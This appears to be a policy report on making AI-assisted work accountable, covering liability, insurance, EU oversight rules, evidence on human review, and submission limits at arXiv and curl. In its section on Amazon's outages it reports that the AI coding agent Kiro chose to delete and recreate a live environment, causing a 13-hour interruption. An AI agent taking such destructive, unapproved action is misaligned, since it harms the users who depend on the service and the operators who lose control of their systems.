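These counts show that sanctions haven't been enough to stop the problem, but they don't show that sanctions have failed. Use of AI has also grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for, so they probably catch a larger share of the fabrications. Charlotin's database tracks court decisions (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*), so it misses fabrications that no court noticed. To measure deterrence, researchers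 would need to compare the share of AI-assisted filings that contain a fabrication before and after sanctions became common.

According to Hicks, most of the decisions involve people who represent themselves. They have no licence to lose and often use AI because they can't get a lawyer. Many have probably never heard of the sanctions, and a large fine would do little if they can't pay it.

Current penalties already make checking well worth the cost for lawyers. Suppose looking up every citation in a filing takes $100 of a lawyer's time and catches 90% of fabrications. If the court notices half of all fabrications, and each one it notices costs the lawyer $10,000, checking saves money when more than 2.2% of filings contain one. With an automatic look-up that costs $1, that threshold falls to 0.02%. Lawyers who still skip the check may not know the risk, or may believe that they have checked.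 Larger fines would not help much with either problem. Free checking tools might help more, and the Free Law Project, which published Hicks's article, builds them.

Courts have two advantages over consultancies' clients. The opposing lawyer has a reason to check citations, because exposing a false one helps their side. The judge can also punish a fabrication without anyone having to show that it changed the outcome.

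### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult.

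The directive addresses the problem of tracing harm better than a refund does, but it covers few of the errors that matter here. It compensates individuals for death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not for purely financial losses, and it does not treat information as a product. A patient hurt by faulty diagnostic software could have a claim, but a jobseeker who lost benefits because of a badly researched report would have to seek a remedy elsewhere.

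The directive also puts most of the liability on manufacturers. A hospital or consultancy that uses an AI system without substantially modifying it usually doesn't count as a manufacturer. The developer therefore has more reason to make the system safe, but the deployer has little new reason to check its output. In 2025 the European Commission decided to withdraw its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability, which would have made it easier to sue deployers for negligence. It is too early to tell whether the new rules deter careless work.

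### Insurance

Insurance can weaken the incentive to check. If an insurer covers all but the first $100 of the firm's $500 loss from each missed error, the firm's break-even error rate rises from 13.3% to 67%. The insurer can restore the incentive by requiring checks or by charging less to firms that make fewer errors. Both require knowing how often the firm's AI work is wrong, which is another reason to check random samples.

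Some insurers prefer to avoid the risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability cover. A firm with this exclusion has to pay for such harm itself, which gives it more reason to check AI work if it can afford to pay, but its victims may go uncompensated if it can't.

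Other insurers sell cover designed for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has offered guarantees on the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that cover losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The insurer has to test the tool before pricing such a policy. This testing could give outsiders a useful signal of quality, but there is no good evidence yet that insured firms make fewer errors.

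AI risk is hard to insure because many customers may depend on the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of a claim each year. If their failures are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims every year. If the firms all use one model and fail together, the insurer will have no claims in most years and 10,000 in a bad one. The average is the same, but the bad year could bankrupt the insurer.

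Catalini and colleagues think that insurers can't price the risk until regulators require standard incident reports and records of what AI agents did. They also warn that private insurers may be unable to cover the largest failures. Where insurance is possible, they expect software companies to compete by guaranteeing results and paying when an agent fails, which they call "Liability-as-a-Service". Only companies with a lot of capital could make such promises, so a few large ones might dominate the market.

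### Objections to liability

Critics of liability argue that the harm from poor AI work is often impossible to trace. If Western Australia merged its universities partly because of a wrong total, nobody could establish what it would have done with the right one. The damage may also appear years later or be spread over thousands of people who each lose too little to sue. In theory, higher penalties for the errors that are discovered can make up for this. But a firm that must pay a hundred times the harm because 99 other errors went unnoticed will think the penalty unfair, and a court may agree.

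For errors that are easy to prove, it is better to penalise the error instead of the harm, as courts do with invented citations. This won't work for a poor choice of method or a missing argument, because experts may disagree about whether there was an error.

Another objection is that a firm can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a rare error would do $1 million of harm and the firm deploying the AI has $200,000. Even if the law makes the firm liable for all the harm, it will treat the error as a $200,000 loss and check too little. A large company can create the same problem on purpose by putting risky work in a small subsidiary. Catalini and colleagues suggest requiring deployers of highly autonomous agents to buy insurance or set aside money in proportion to the possible harm. This would protect victims better, but it would also shut out small competitors, including careful ones.

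The strongest objection is that liability could stop useful work. Under full liability in the worked example, the firm would pay $40 per report for the check and an average of $100 for the errors that get through. If clients value the report at more than $140 plus the cost of producing it, they can pay a higher price and the work continues. If they value it at less, the report does more harm than good to the people counted, so stopping it is an improvement.

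This reasoning fails when a report also benefits people who don't pay for it. A charity that uses AI to translate medical advice might help thousands of people who pay it nothing, but liability would still make it pay for its errors. Liability could also do harm if it applied only to AI. If people made errors in 8% of reports and AI doing the same job made them in 5%, a firm that had to pay only for the AI's errors might switch back to people, and more of its reports would contain errors. Penalizing the same error equally, whether a person or an AI made it, would avoid this.

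Liability may also lead firms to collect approvals instead of checking the work. If a firm can defend itself in court by showing that a person approved the work, it has a reason to settle for a signature, which costs much less than a review that catches 60% of the errors.

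## Do rules that require a human to approve AI output work?

Liability penalizes firms for bad results but lets them decide how to avoid them. Oversight laws prescribe part of the method by requiring that a person be able to understand and overrule the AI and, in a few cases, that a person approve its output before anyone acts on it. The protection this gives depends on what that person can find out and how much time they have to review the output.

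### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems. These include AI used in hiring, credit scoring, welfare benefits and policing, and AI in products such as medical devices. The table summarises the European Commission's *Article 14* and lists what each clause leaves open.

| Clause | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | People can oversee the system effectively while it is in use | What counts as effective |
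| 14(2) | Oversight aims to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse | How much risk may remain |
| 14(3) | Measures match the risk, the system's autonomy and its context; the developer builds them in, specifies them for the deployer, or both | How many overseers there are |
| 14(4)(a) | Overseers can understand the system's abilities and limits and notice anomalies | How many anomalies they must catch |
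| 14(4)(b) | They can remain aware of automation bias | Whether awareness changes what they do |
| 14(4)(c) | They can interpret the output correctly | Whether they see the evidence behind it |
| 14(4)(d) | They can disregard, override or reverse the output | Whether overriding costs them time or favour |
| 14(4)(e) | They can halt the system safely | Who does the work while it is off |
| 14(5) | For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, two competent people separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it | Whether police, border and asylum authorities are exempt |

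Only the last clause requires human review. The others require that oversight be possible, "as appropriate and proportionate", so a bank might comply by having someone monitor its credit-scoring system without looking at most individual decisions. EU or national law can also lift the two-person rule for police and border authorities, whose mistakes can deprive people of their liberty.

Deployers have their own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. The two articles cover the overseer's skill, information and authority, but not how much time they have. An employer who gave a trained and authorised reviewer 300 files a day could argue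 that it had complied, since Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, while a regulator could reply that nobody can oversee that many "effectively".

No regulator has yet had to settle that argument. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement by the Council of the EU, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in products. Even then, they will not cover most of the faulty AI work done in offices. Drafting a consultancy report is not a high-risk use, so Article 14 would not have applied to Deloitte's report with its invented references.

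### The right to contest a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: the person has explicitly consented, the decision is necessary for a contract, or a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the organisation must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. PANELFIT's *Right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller* explains that the reviewer must have the authority and ability to change the result.

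The lawyer Thomas Helbing points out in *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* that the ban on "solely" automated decisions no longer applies if a person can change the machine's result on its merits and uses that power. An organisation can therefore avoid Article 22 by having such a person review the result before the decision, and the applicant then loses the right to ask for human intervention afterwards. A reviewer who only clicks "approve" should not count, but a rejected applicant has no easy way to find out how long the reviewer looked. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023 by ruling, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

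The European Commission has proposed rewording the article. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the new version would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft circulated among member states in March appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Member states agreed their position on the wider package in October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

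### A doctor for every refusal

California goes further than Article 14 in health insurance. Under SB 1120, a state law in force since January 2025, health insurers may use AI to process requests for treatment, but only a licensed physician or other qualified health professional may refuse, delay or reduce care as medically unnecessary. That person must consider the patient's own history and circumstances.

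The law sets no minimum time for this, and an earlier case shows why that matters. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed off on refusing more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Insurance rules in many states already required a doctor to review such refusals. Cigna replied that the software did simple matching and was not AI, and that the reviews came after treatment, so nobody went without care. The second point is fair as far as harm is concerned, but a doctor still could not open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds.

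### Green's case against human oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, made the best-known argument against requiring human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green surveyed 41 policies and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made with no human involvement, as the GDPR does. Others require that officials be free to reject the algorithm's advice. The most demanding require "meaningful" human involvement, which usually means that officials must understand the tool and resist automation bias.

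Green argues that people mostly can't do what any of these policies require. A ban on fully automated decisions is easy to satisfy with a token reviewer. Officials who have discretion often use it badly, overriding good advice and following bad advice. Neither explanations nor training has reliably taught people to recognise when an algorithm is wrong.

If that is right, requiring human approval can also do harm, because it makes flawed systems easier to adopt. An agency can answer any complaint about a tool's accuracy by saying that a person makes the final decision. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consider risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial program whose workings the company kept secret. One of its conditions was that the score must not determine the sentence. The court thus relied partly on judges' discretion to justify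 the use of a score that judges had no means of checking.

This part of the argument rests on the claim that overseers can't catch most errors. If they could, an agency would be right to find their presence reassuring. The argument therefore depends largely on how people respond when researchers give them bad recommendations.

### When the recommendation is biased or wrong

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest experiments on human oversight of AI, described in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. Some worked with an AI that discriminated, and others with one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow the recommendations of either AI, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.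 In later interviews, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

Even careful reviewers can miss discrimination, because it is often a pattern across many decisions and a reviewer sees one at a time. Suppose an AI rejects 40% of foreign applicants and 30% of equally qualified local ones. Each rejection would look ordinary. A statistician would need about 350 applicants in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, but wouldn't need to approve or reject any of them. For this kind of fault, the AI Act's monitoring duties are more promising than requiring a person to approve every decision.

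People who override an algorithm's recommendations can add bias as well as remove it. The economist Alex Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky after the state required judges to consult a risk score. Among moderate-risk defendants with similar scores, judges were more likely to override a recommendation of release without money bail if the defendant was Black than if the defendant was white.

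People can also make a good system less accurate. Margondai and colleagues discuss a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with AI did worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Most of the experiments used simple systems that predate today's language models. Results varied enormously, but the combination tended to beat both the person and the AI alone when the people were better at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

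For example, suppose an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions, and a reviewer overturns 40 of the decisions, of which 15 were wrong and 25 were right. The reviewer has corrected 30% of the errors, but the total has risen from 50 to 60 because the reviewer also overturned 2.6% of the correct decisions. The review might still be worthwhile if the 15 errors it corrected were far more harmful than the 25 it introduced, but an approval rule does nothing to ensure that.

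### The moral crumple zone

When oversight fails, the overseer is the obvious person to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it.

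One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had hardly ever practised. Bainbridge had described almost exactly this situation 26 years earlier. Much of the public discussion after the crash was about pilot error.

After a later accident, prosecutors charged the human overseer but not the company. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber had recently cut the crew of each car from two people to one, and had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver did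 fail at the job, but according to vigilance research, many people would eventually fail at it too.

Organisations can use approval rules to create the same position on purpose. If the law requires a named person to sign, an organisation that wants protection has a reason to choose someone junior and give them a long queue. Article 26 partly protects against this, because a deployer that appoints an overseer without authority or support is itself in breach.

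### Amazon's outages

Amazon's experience in the winter of 2025–26 shows how hard it is to tell, after a failure, whether another approver would have prevented it. In mid-December, engineers at its cloud division, Amazon Web Services, let the company's AI coding agent, Kiro, change a live system. The Standard relays a Financial Times report that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption.

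Amazon responded that the interruption affected a single service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers enquired about it. It blamed misconfigured access controls and said the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It called the involvement of AI "a coincidence", according to The Decoder. Amazon may well be right about the cause, but an agent can use excessive permissions faster than a person would, and can delete things a person would hesitate to delete. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review before anyone gets access to live systems.

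The retail website then had four severe incidents in one week in March. NDTV, citing internal documents obtained by Business Insider, gives details of two:

- On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. The incident produced about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and Amazon's AI assistant Q was a contributing factor.
- On 5 March, an outage led to 6.3 million lost orders. Someone had released a change without going through the formal documentation and approval process.

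By these figures, Amazon lost more than 50 times as many orders in the second incident as in the first, and it already had an approval step that should have covered the second. A system that blocked unapproved changes would have helped, but a rule requiring more approvals would not have if engineers could still release changes without them.

Accounts differ on what Amazon did next. The Financial Times, citing an email from the senior vice president Dave Treadwell, reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies that any such requirement exists (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*), but some later commentary, such as Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, still treats the rule as fact. In its published correction, Amazon also wrote that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code.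 In that incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki.

However, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an early version of a briefing for the weekly operations meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. Outsiders can't tell whether this was a correction or an attempt to avoid embarrassment. The two accounts also overlap more than they seem to, because bad advice from an AI can cause an outage even if a person types every line of the change. A senior engineer reviewing that change would have caught the fault only if they knew the wiki was out of date.

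A separate, temporary measure is less in doubt. For 90 days, each change to about 335 critical retail systems needed two reviewers, fuller documentation and automated checks. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes this as a way to add "controlled friction". The measure seems to have covered changes made with or without AI, which would fit Amazon's denial that it made special rules for AI. Limiting the extra review to the most critical systems was sensible, because it used scarce reviewer time where a failure would do the most harm.

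Amazon's engineers may have had less time to review code after the company laid off about 14,000 corporate employees in October 2025 and another 16,000 the following January. According to heise's *AI coding tools caused outages at Amazon*, some developers told the Financial Times that critical incidents had increased since the cuts, but Amazon denies a connection. Many of those who left in October were middle managers, and it isn't public how many of the 30,000 reviewed code, so the layoffs are only a plausible cause of any increase. An Amazon engineer quoted in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) said colleagues had come to rely on AI so much that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether".

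If a company requires more approvals while laying off engineers, there is less time for each review. As an invented example, suppose 20 senior engineers can each spend 10 hours a week on review, and their teams make 400 changes a week. With one review per change, each review can take 30 minutes. Requiring two reviews cuts this to 15 minutes, and losing four of the engineers cuts it to 12. If one 30-minute review catches 80% of faults, two 12-minute reviews match it only if each catches about 55% and the faults one reviewer misses are independent of those the other misses. A company that requires a second approval without adding reviewers could therefore end up with weaker checking than before.

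### Robodebt, with and without a reviewer

Australia removed human review from a decision with much higher stakes, without using AI. From 2016, its welfare agency ran an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover benefits from people it believed had been overpaid. The software took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. The agency then demanded repayment unless the person could prove they didn't owe it. Previously, staff had investigated apparent overpayments before raising a debt.

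The government eventually conceded in court that this use of averages was unlawful. It had raised more than A$1.7 billion in debts against about 433,000 people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

Robodebt suggests that the value of human approval depends on whether reviewers investigate each case and can stop a faulty method, though people often cite it as proof simply that a human must approve such decisions. Officers would have caught many false debts by investigating each case, but almost none if their instructions were to check the arithmetic and approve, because the arithmetic correctly applied a faulty method. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging lacked a legal basis. From 2017, tribunal members cancelled debts in individual cases. The department accepted each ruling without appealing and kept using the method on everyone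 else. The lawyers and tribunal members saw the fault years before the scheme ended, but none of them had the authority to stop it.

A similar scheme in Michigan allows a rough comparison of accusations made with and without human involvement. Between 2013 and 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse claimants of fraud. Robert Charette reported in IEEE Spectrum in 2018 that 85% of the 40,195 accusations made by the software alone were wrong, compared with 44% of the 22,589 in which a person had some involvement. Involving a person may have halved the error rate, although some of the gap could be due to other differences between the cases. Even with a person involved, nearly half of those accused were innocent.

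### The Minab strike

Reviewers have the least time to decide in war. In the first 24 hours of the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the Maven system, built by the company Palantir, helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that officials blamed outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and ignored warnings. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. By late November, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

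A pace of a thousand targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't by itself show that human approval was nominal. At that pace, 21 people working around the clock could give each target half an hour, and staff may have examined many of the targets before the war. It matters more whether the people approving a strike had newer information than the system did. If both relied on the same old record of what a building was for, the approver could have spent an hour on the target and still agreed with the system.

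### The case for a named approver

The best evidence for approval rules comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the system show wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff, who didn't know about the fault, were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

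Staff in the same county also reduced the racial gap in investigations. In a 2022 study, Cheng and colleagues calculated that the algorithm alone would have selected Black and white children for investigation at rates 20 percentage points apart. With staff making the decisions, the gap was 9 points.

The staff in Allegheny had an advantage over the participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, which could explain why the results seem to contradict each other. Callers had given the staff details of the allegation that the algorithm did not use, so they could notice when a score didn't fit the story. They were also doing their regular job, with real families, while the experiment was an online exercise. Without independent information to check the AI's output against, an approver can judge only whether it looks plausible.

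Another argument for requiring human approval is that a rejected applicant can ask a named official for reasons, and a tribunal can question that official on appeal. The Robodebt rulings cancelled the debts of those who appealed, though they changed nothing for most people. A named approver may also check more carefully when they have to justify their decisions, but the experiments on accountability gave mixed results.

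An approver can be useful without catching subtle errors. Someone who notices only that a proposed benefit cut is ten times too large, or that a command would delete a live database, can prevent a disaster with little effort. This is a good reason to keep a person who can stop the system, but it doesn't justify telling the public that a person has reviewed every decision.

### Proof before adoption

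Green proposes instead that an agency justify in writing, before it adopts an algorithm, why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all. If the agency planned to rely on human oversight, it would also have to show evidence that people can do that oversight effectively. It could go ahead only after the public and its representatives had reviewed and approved the justification. If tests showed that overseers missed most of the errors, the agency would have to find a better arrangement or do without the algorithm.

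An agency could run such a test on old cases whose right answers it knows, comparing staff alone, the algorithm alone, and staff with the algorithm. It would need about 12,000 cases in each group to reliably tell an overall error rate of 8% from one of 9%. Measuring whether reviewers catch errors takes far fewer cases. About 40 planted errors for each arrangement are enough to distinguish reviewers who catch 80% of them from reviewers who catch half, though somewhat more are needed if only a few people do all the reviewing.

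Green wrote about governments, and the proposal fits them best. A welfare office decides the same kind of case thousands of times, and voters can reasonably ask for a say in how it does so. A software company changes its tools every few months and would object to seeking public approval each time, though it could still run the tests. Delaying a better tool also harms claimants. If caseworkers wrongly refuse 12% of claims and a new tool would cut that to 8%, then during each year of tests and hearings, four more claimants in every 100 are wrongly refused than would be with the tool. An agency could reduce this harm by starting with a randomised trial in a few offices, which would produce the evidence while some claimants benefited.

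By repeating the test a year after adoption, the agency could also learn whether reviewers still catch errors after seeing mostly correct output for that long. Article 14 doesn't require this measurement, but a regulator deciding whether people can oversee a system "effectively" could reasonably ask for the results. Deployers of stand-alone high-risk systems have until December 2027 to collect them.

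## How can journals, courts and software projects limit what reaches their reviewers?

Anyone can send work to a journal, a court or an open-source software project. AI has made this easy, but a volunteer or a public official still has to read what arrives.

The imbalance is severe at curl, a free program for transferring data that is built into macOS and Windows. Anyone can report a suspected security flaw to the project. In July 2025 its founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that each report occupied three or four of the team's seven members for 30 minutes to three hours apiece. A false report that took a minute to generate could therefore take up 1.5 to 12 hours of the team's combined time.

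Institutions have four main devices for reducing such a load without hiring more reviewers.

| Device | What the sender faces | Who bears most of the burden | Usual way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota | A maximum number of submissions | Prolific senders, good or bad | Co-authors or extra accounts submit |
| Price | A fee, a deposit or the loss of a reward | People with little money | Anyone who expects to gain more than the price pays it |
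| Identity and reputation | A trusted member must vouch for them | Newcomers without contacts | Members endorse people they barely know |
| Disclosure and certification | A declaration about AI use or checking | Honest senders | Others make a false declaration |

### arXiv's quotas

arXiv's 2025 rule on review articles and position papers in computer science, mentioned earlier, requires authors to provide proof of acceptance elsewhere, as The Decoder reports. This saves arXiv's moderators work by relying on reviewers at journals and conferences, who may be just as overloaded.

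A general limit followed on 1 October 2026. Each person may now submit up to two papers per calendar month and have up to three active submissions at once. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect from authors who use AI. According to a summary by the mathematics blogger theHigherGeometer (2026), rejected papers count towards the limit, but papers that a co-author submits do not.

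The limit targets a small group. Relatively few authors send many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time, according to Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council (quoted in Gault, 2026). Other people's papers can then wait for days or weeks.

arXiv received 40,363 papers in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The monthly total rose 4.4%, but October has an extra day, and the daily average rose only 1.1%. One month is too short to judge the rule, especially since nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it.

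A per-person limit can't do much about growth that comes from more people submitting. If 500 people had each been sending eight papers a month, cutting them to two would remove 3,000 papers, about 7% of September's total. Growth at the rate of the past two years would replace these in under three months. The limit could still be worthwhile if those 3,000 papers were the ones that took moderators longest to reject. To find out, arXiv would need to publish rejection rates and waiting times from before and after October.

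Large collaborations can also take turns submitting, as the blogger telescoper (2026) predicts. This is harmless when the papers are good, but a business that sells papers could do the same.

Public bodies may not be free to set quotas. Naito describes a rule the US patent office adopted in 2007 that guaranteed applicants only 25 claims (the numbered statements of what a patent covers). Opponents challenged it in court, and the office withdrew it two years later.

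### Ending curl's bug bounty

The curl project used to run a bug bounty, which paid people who found real security flaws. When a report takes almost no effort to write, even a tiny chance of a reward makes it worth sending. In 2025, fewer than 5% of reports described a real vulnerability. On 1 February 2026, the project stopped paying and moved its reporting from the bounty platform HackerOne to GitHub.

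Fewer reports arrived at first. Stenberg, the project's founder, warned in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026* that the drop might be temporary and noted that some AI slop was still arriving. The project returned to HackerOne on 1 March, but Stenberg confirmed that it would still pay no rewards.

After the project removed the reward, the number of reports rose to about double the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% of them described real vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*. The better quality seems to have come from changes in tooling rather than from this decision. When someone asked what the project had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder, answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Maintainers of more than 20 other projects saw the same rise in volume and quality, which supports this explanation.

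Better reports made the team busier. The number of reports doubled and the share describing real flaws at least tripled, so the team had at least six times as many flaws to fix. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, describes how someone has to write a patch for each flaw, work out when it entered the code and explain it to users. Very few reporters contribute a fix, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*. By May the project was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post that Willison (2026) quotes.

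The team stopped accepting vulnerability reports throughout July 2026. The maintainers used the time to rest and to work on features they had neglected, and Stenberg said the closure was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He knew of no resulting attacks but said it was too early to be sure. The closure didn't solve the underlying problem, because the flaws remained. In October the project began requiring people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that outsiders could help assess and fix them. Stenberg acknowledges that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws before users get a fix.

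### Deposits and fees

A refundable deposit could discourage bad reports without removing the reward for good ones. Suppose a project pays R for a real flaw and keeps a deposit D if the report is false. If a reporter thinks the report has a chance r of being right, and writing it costs nothing, sending it is worthwhile when

r × R > (1 − r) × D, or r > D / (R + D).

With a reward of $500 and a deposit of $20, a reporter breaks even with a 3.8% chance of being right. Someone who sends guesses with a 1% chance would lose about $15 on each, while a careful researcher with a 50% chance would expect to gain $240. The deposit works only if reporters have a realistic idea of their chances, and someone who believes everything a chatbot tells them might still pay it. It also excludes people who can't easily send $20 abroad, and it gives the project a financial reason to reject reports, though the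 project could avoid this by giving lost deposits to charity.

Patent offices already charge for some of the work that applications create. The European Patent Office charges a fee for each claim after the fifteenth and each page after the thirty-fifth. According to Naito, applicants filed fewer claims after the office raised its claim fees in 2008, but kept the same breadth of protection. Applications have grown longer for two decades where claims are expensive and extra length costs almost nothing. Fees can therefore change what people submit without reducing the work of reading it.

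### Endorsement and vouching

Since January 2026, arXiv has required new authors to get an endorsement from an established author. Previously, an academic email address was enough. The rule makes it harder to open many accounts, and therefore harder to evade a quota. But it does not limit established authors who start submitting more, and Boboris reports a sharp increase in submissions per author.

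Software projects can run a similar system with Vouch, a tool that the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released in 2026. A project keeps a public list of trusted contributors. When someone proposes a change, Vouch automatically checks whether they are on the list, and the project can close the proposal unread if they aren't. A maintainer can vouch for a newcomer, perhaps after a short conversation, or denounce someone who has sent junk. Projects can also rely on each other's lists.

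Vouching saves effort because maintainers assess a person once instead of reading every proposal with equal suspicion. But a contributor's past record is a weaker guide to quality once they switch to having AI write their code. When projects share lists, one maintainer's unfair denouncement can also shut a person out of many projects. There are no good before-and-after figures yet on how many bad proposals Vouch stops, or how many good contributors give up.

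Vouching could be a serious mistake for security reports, because requiring an endorsement would exclude many of the people who find real flaws. According to Stenberg, most of curl's reports come from people who have never reported anything to the project before, often under pseudonyms. Banning individuals after a bad report is less restrictive. Curl tried this, but a banned person could open a new account the next day, according to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software.

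### Declaring AI use or certifying a check

Disclosure rules ask senders whether they used AI. According to LWN, when curl added this question to its form, it worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting they had used AI. Yongyuan He and Yi Bu examined more than 5,000 journals and found no significant difference in the growth of AI-assisted writing between those with AI policies and those without. They also searched the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023, and only 76 disclosed any use of AI. Disclosure may be more common now, but those figures show how little a rule can achieve when nobody enforces it.

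Honest authors also have a reason not to disclose AI use. Naito cites experiments in which people rated the same text as less accurate when it was labelled as AI-generated, whether or not it was true. Software can't reliably identify authors who lie about using AI. Widely used detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of essays by non-native English writers as AI-generated, and simple changes to the prompt let AI text escape detection. A reviewer who can't trust a blank disclosure still has to check every submission.

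A certification rule requires something more useful, a statement that the author has checked the work. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a person had checked whatever it drafted. The federal appeals court for the region considered a similar rule but dropped it in 2024 after lawyers objected. American lawyers already certify that a filing's claims have support when they sign it. The steady rise in court sanctions for invented cases suggests that a signature alone doesn't make people check, though an explicit promise might warn someone who didn't know that AI invents cases.

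arXiv treats some errors as proof that an author did not check. Since May 2026, authors have risked a one-year suspension for submitting unchecked AI output. The threshold is "incontrovertible evidence", such as a reference to a non-existent paper or a leftover instruction from the model to fill in the real numbers, according to CERN Courier (2026). A section chair must confirm each penalty, and authors can appeal, as The Next Web reports. This avoids punishing people for using AI well.

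Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) doubt that arXiv can police the rule at scale, but it may be able to do so for references. Russinovich and colleagues paid four cents per paper for automated checks. At that rate, screening all of September's submissions would have cost about $1,600. People would still have to confirm each suspected fabrication, since automated checks also flag many real references. Authors could also run such a check before submitting and remove the fake references, but any weak arguments would remain.

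### Flow-by-Flow

Naito's "Flow-by-Flow" proposal combines a quota with a requirement that people spend time to submit work. It is meant to keep submissions within review capacity without having a human or an AI judge their quality. Human screening would use up the time it was meant to save, and AI screening could make mistakes that senders learn to exploit.

A computer first estimates how much work each submission will take. It counts features such as pages, claims and references, and divides each count by the median for that field before generative AI became common. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the results, the score is

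S = max(1, x₁)^w₁ × max(1, x₂)^w₂ × …

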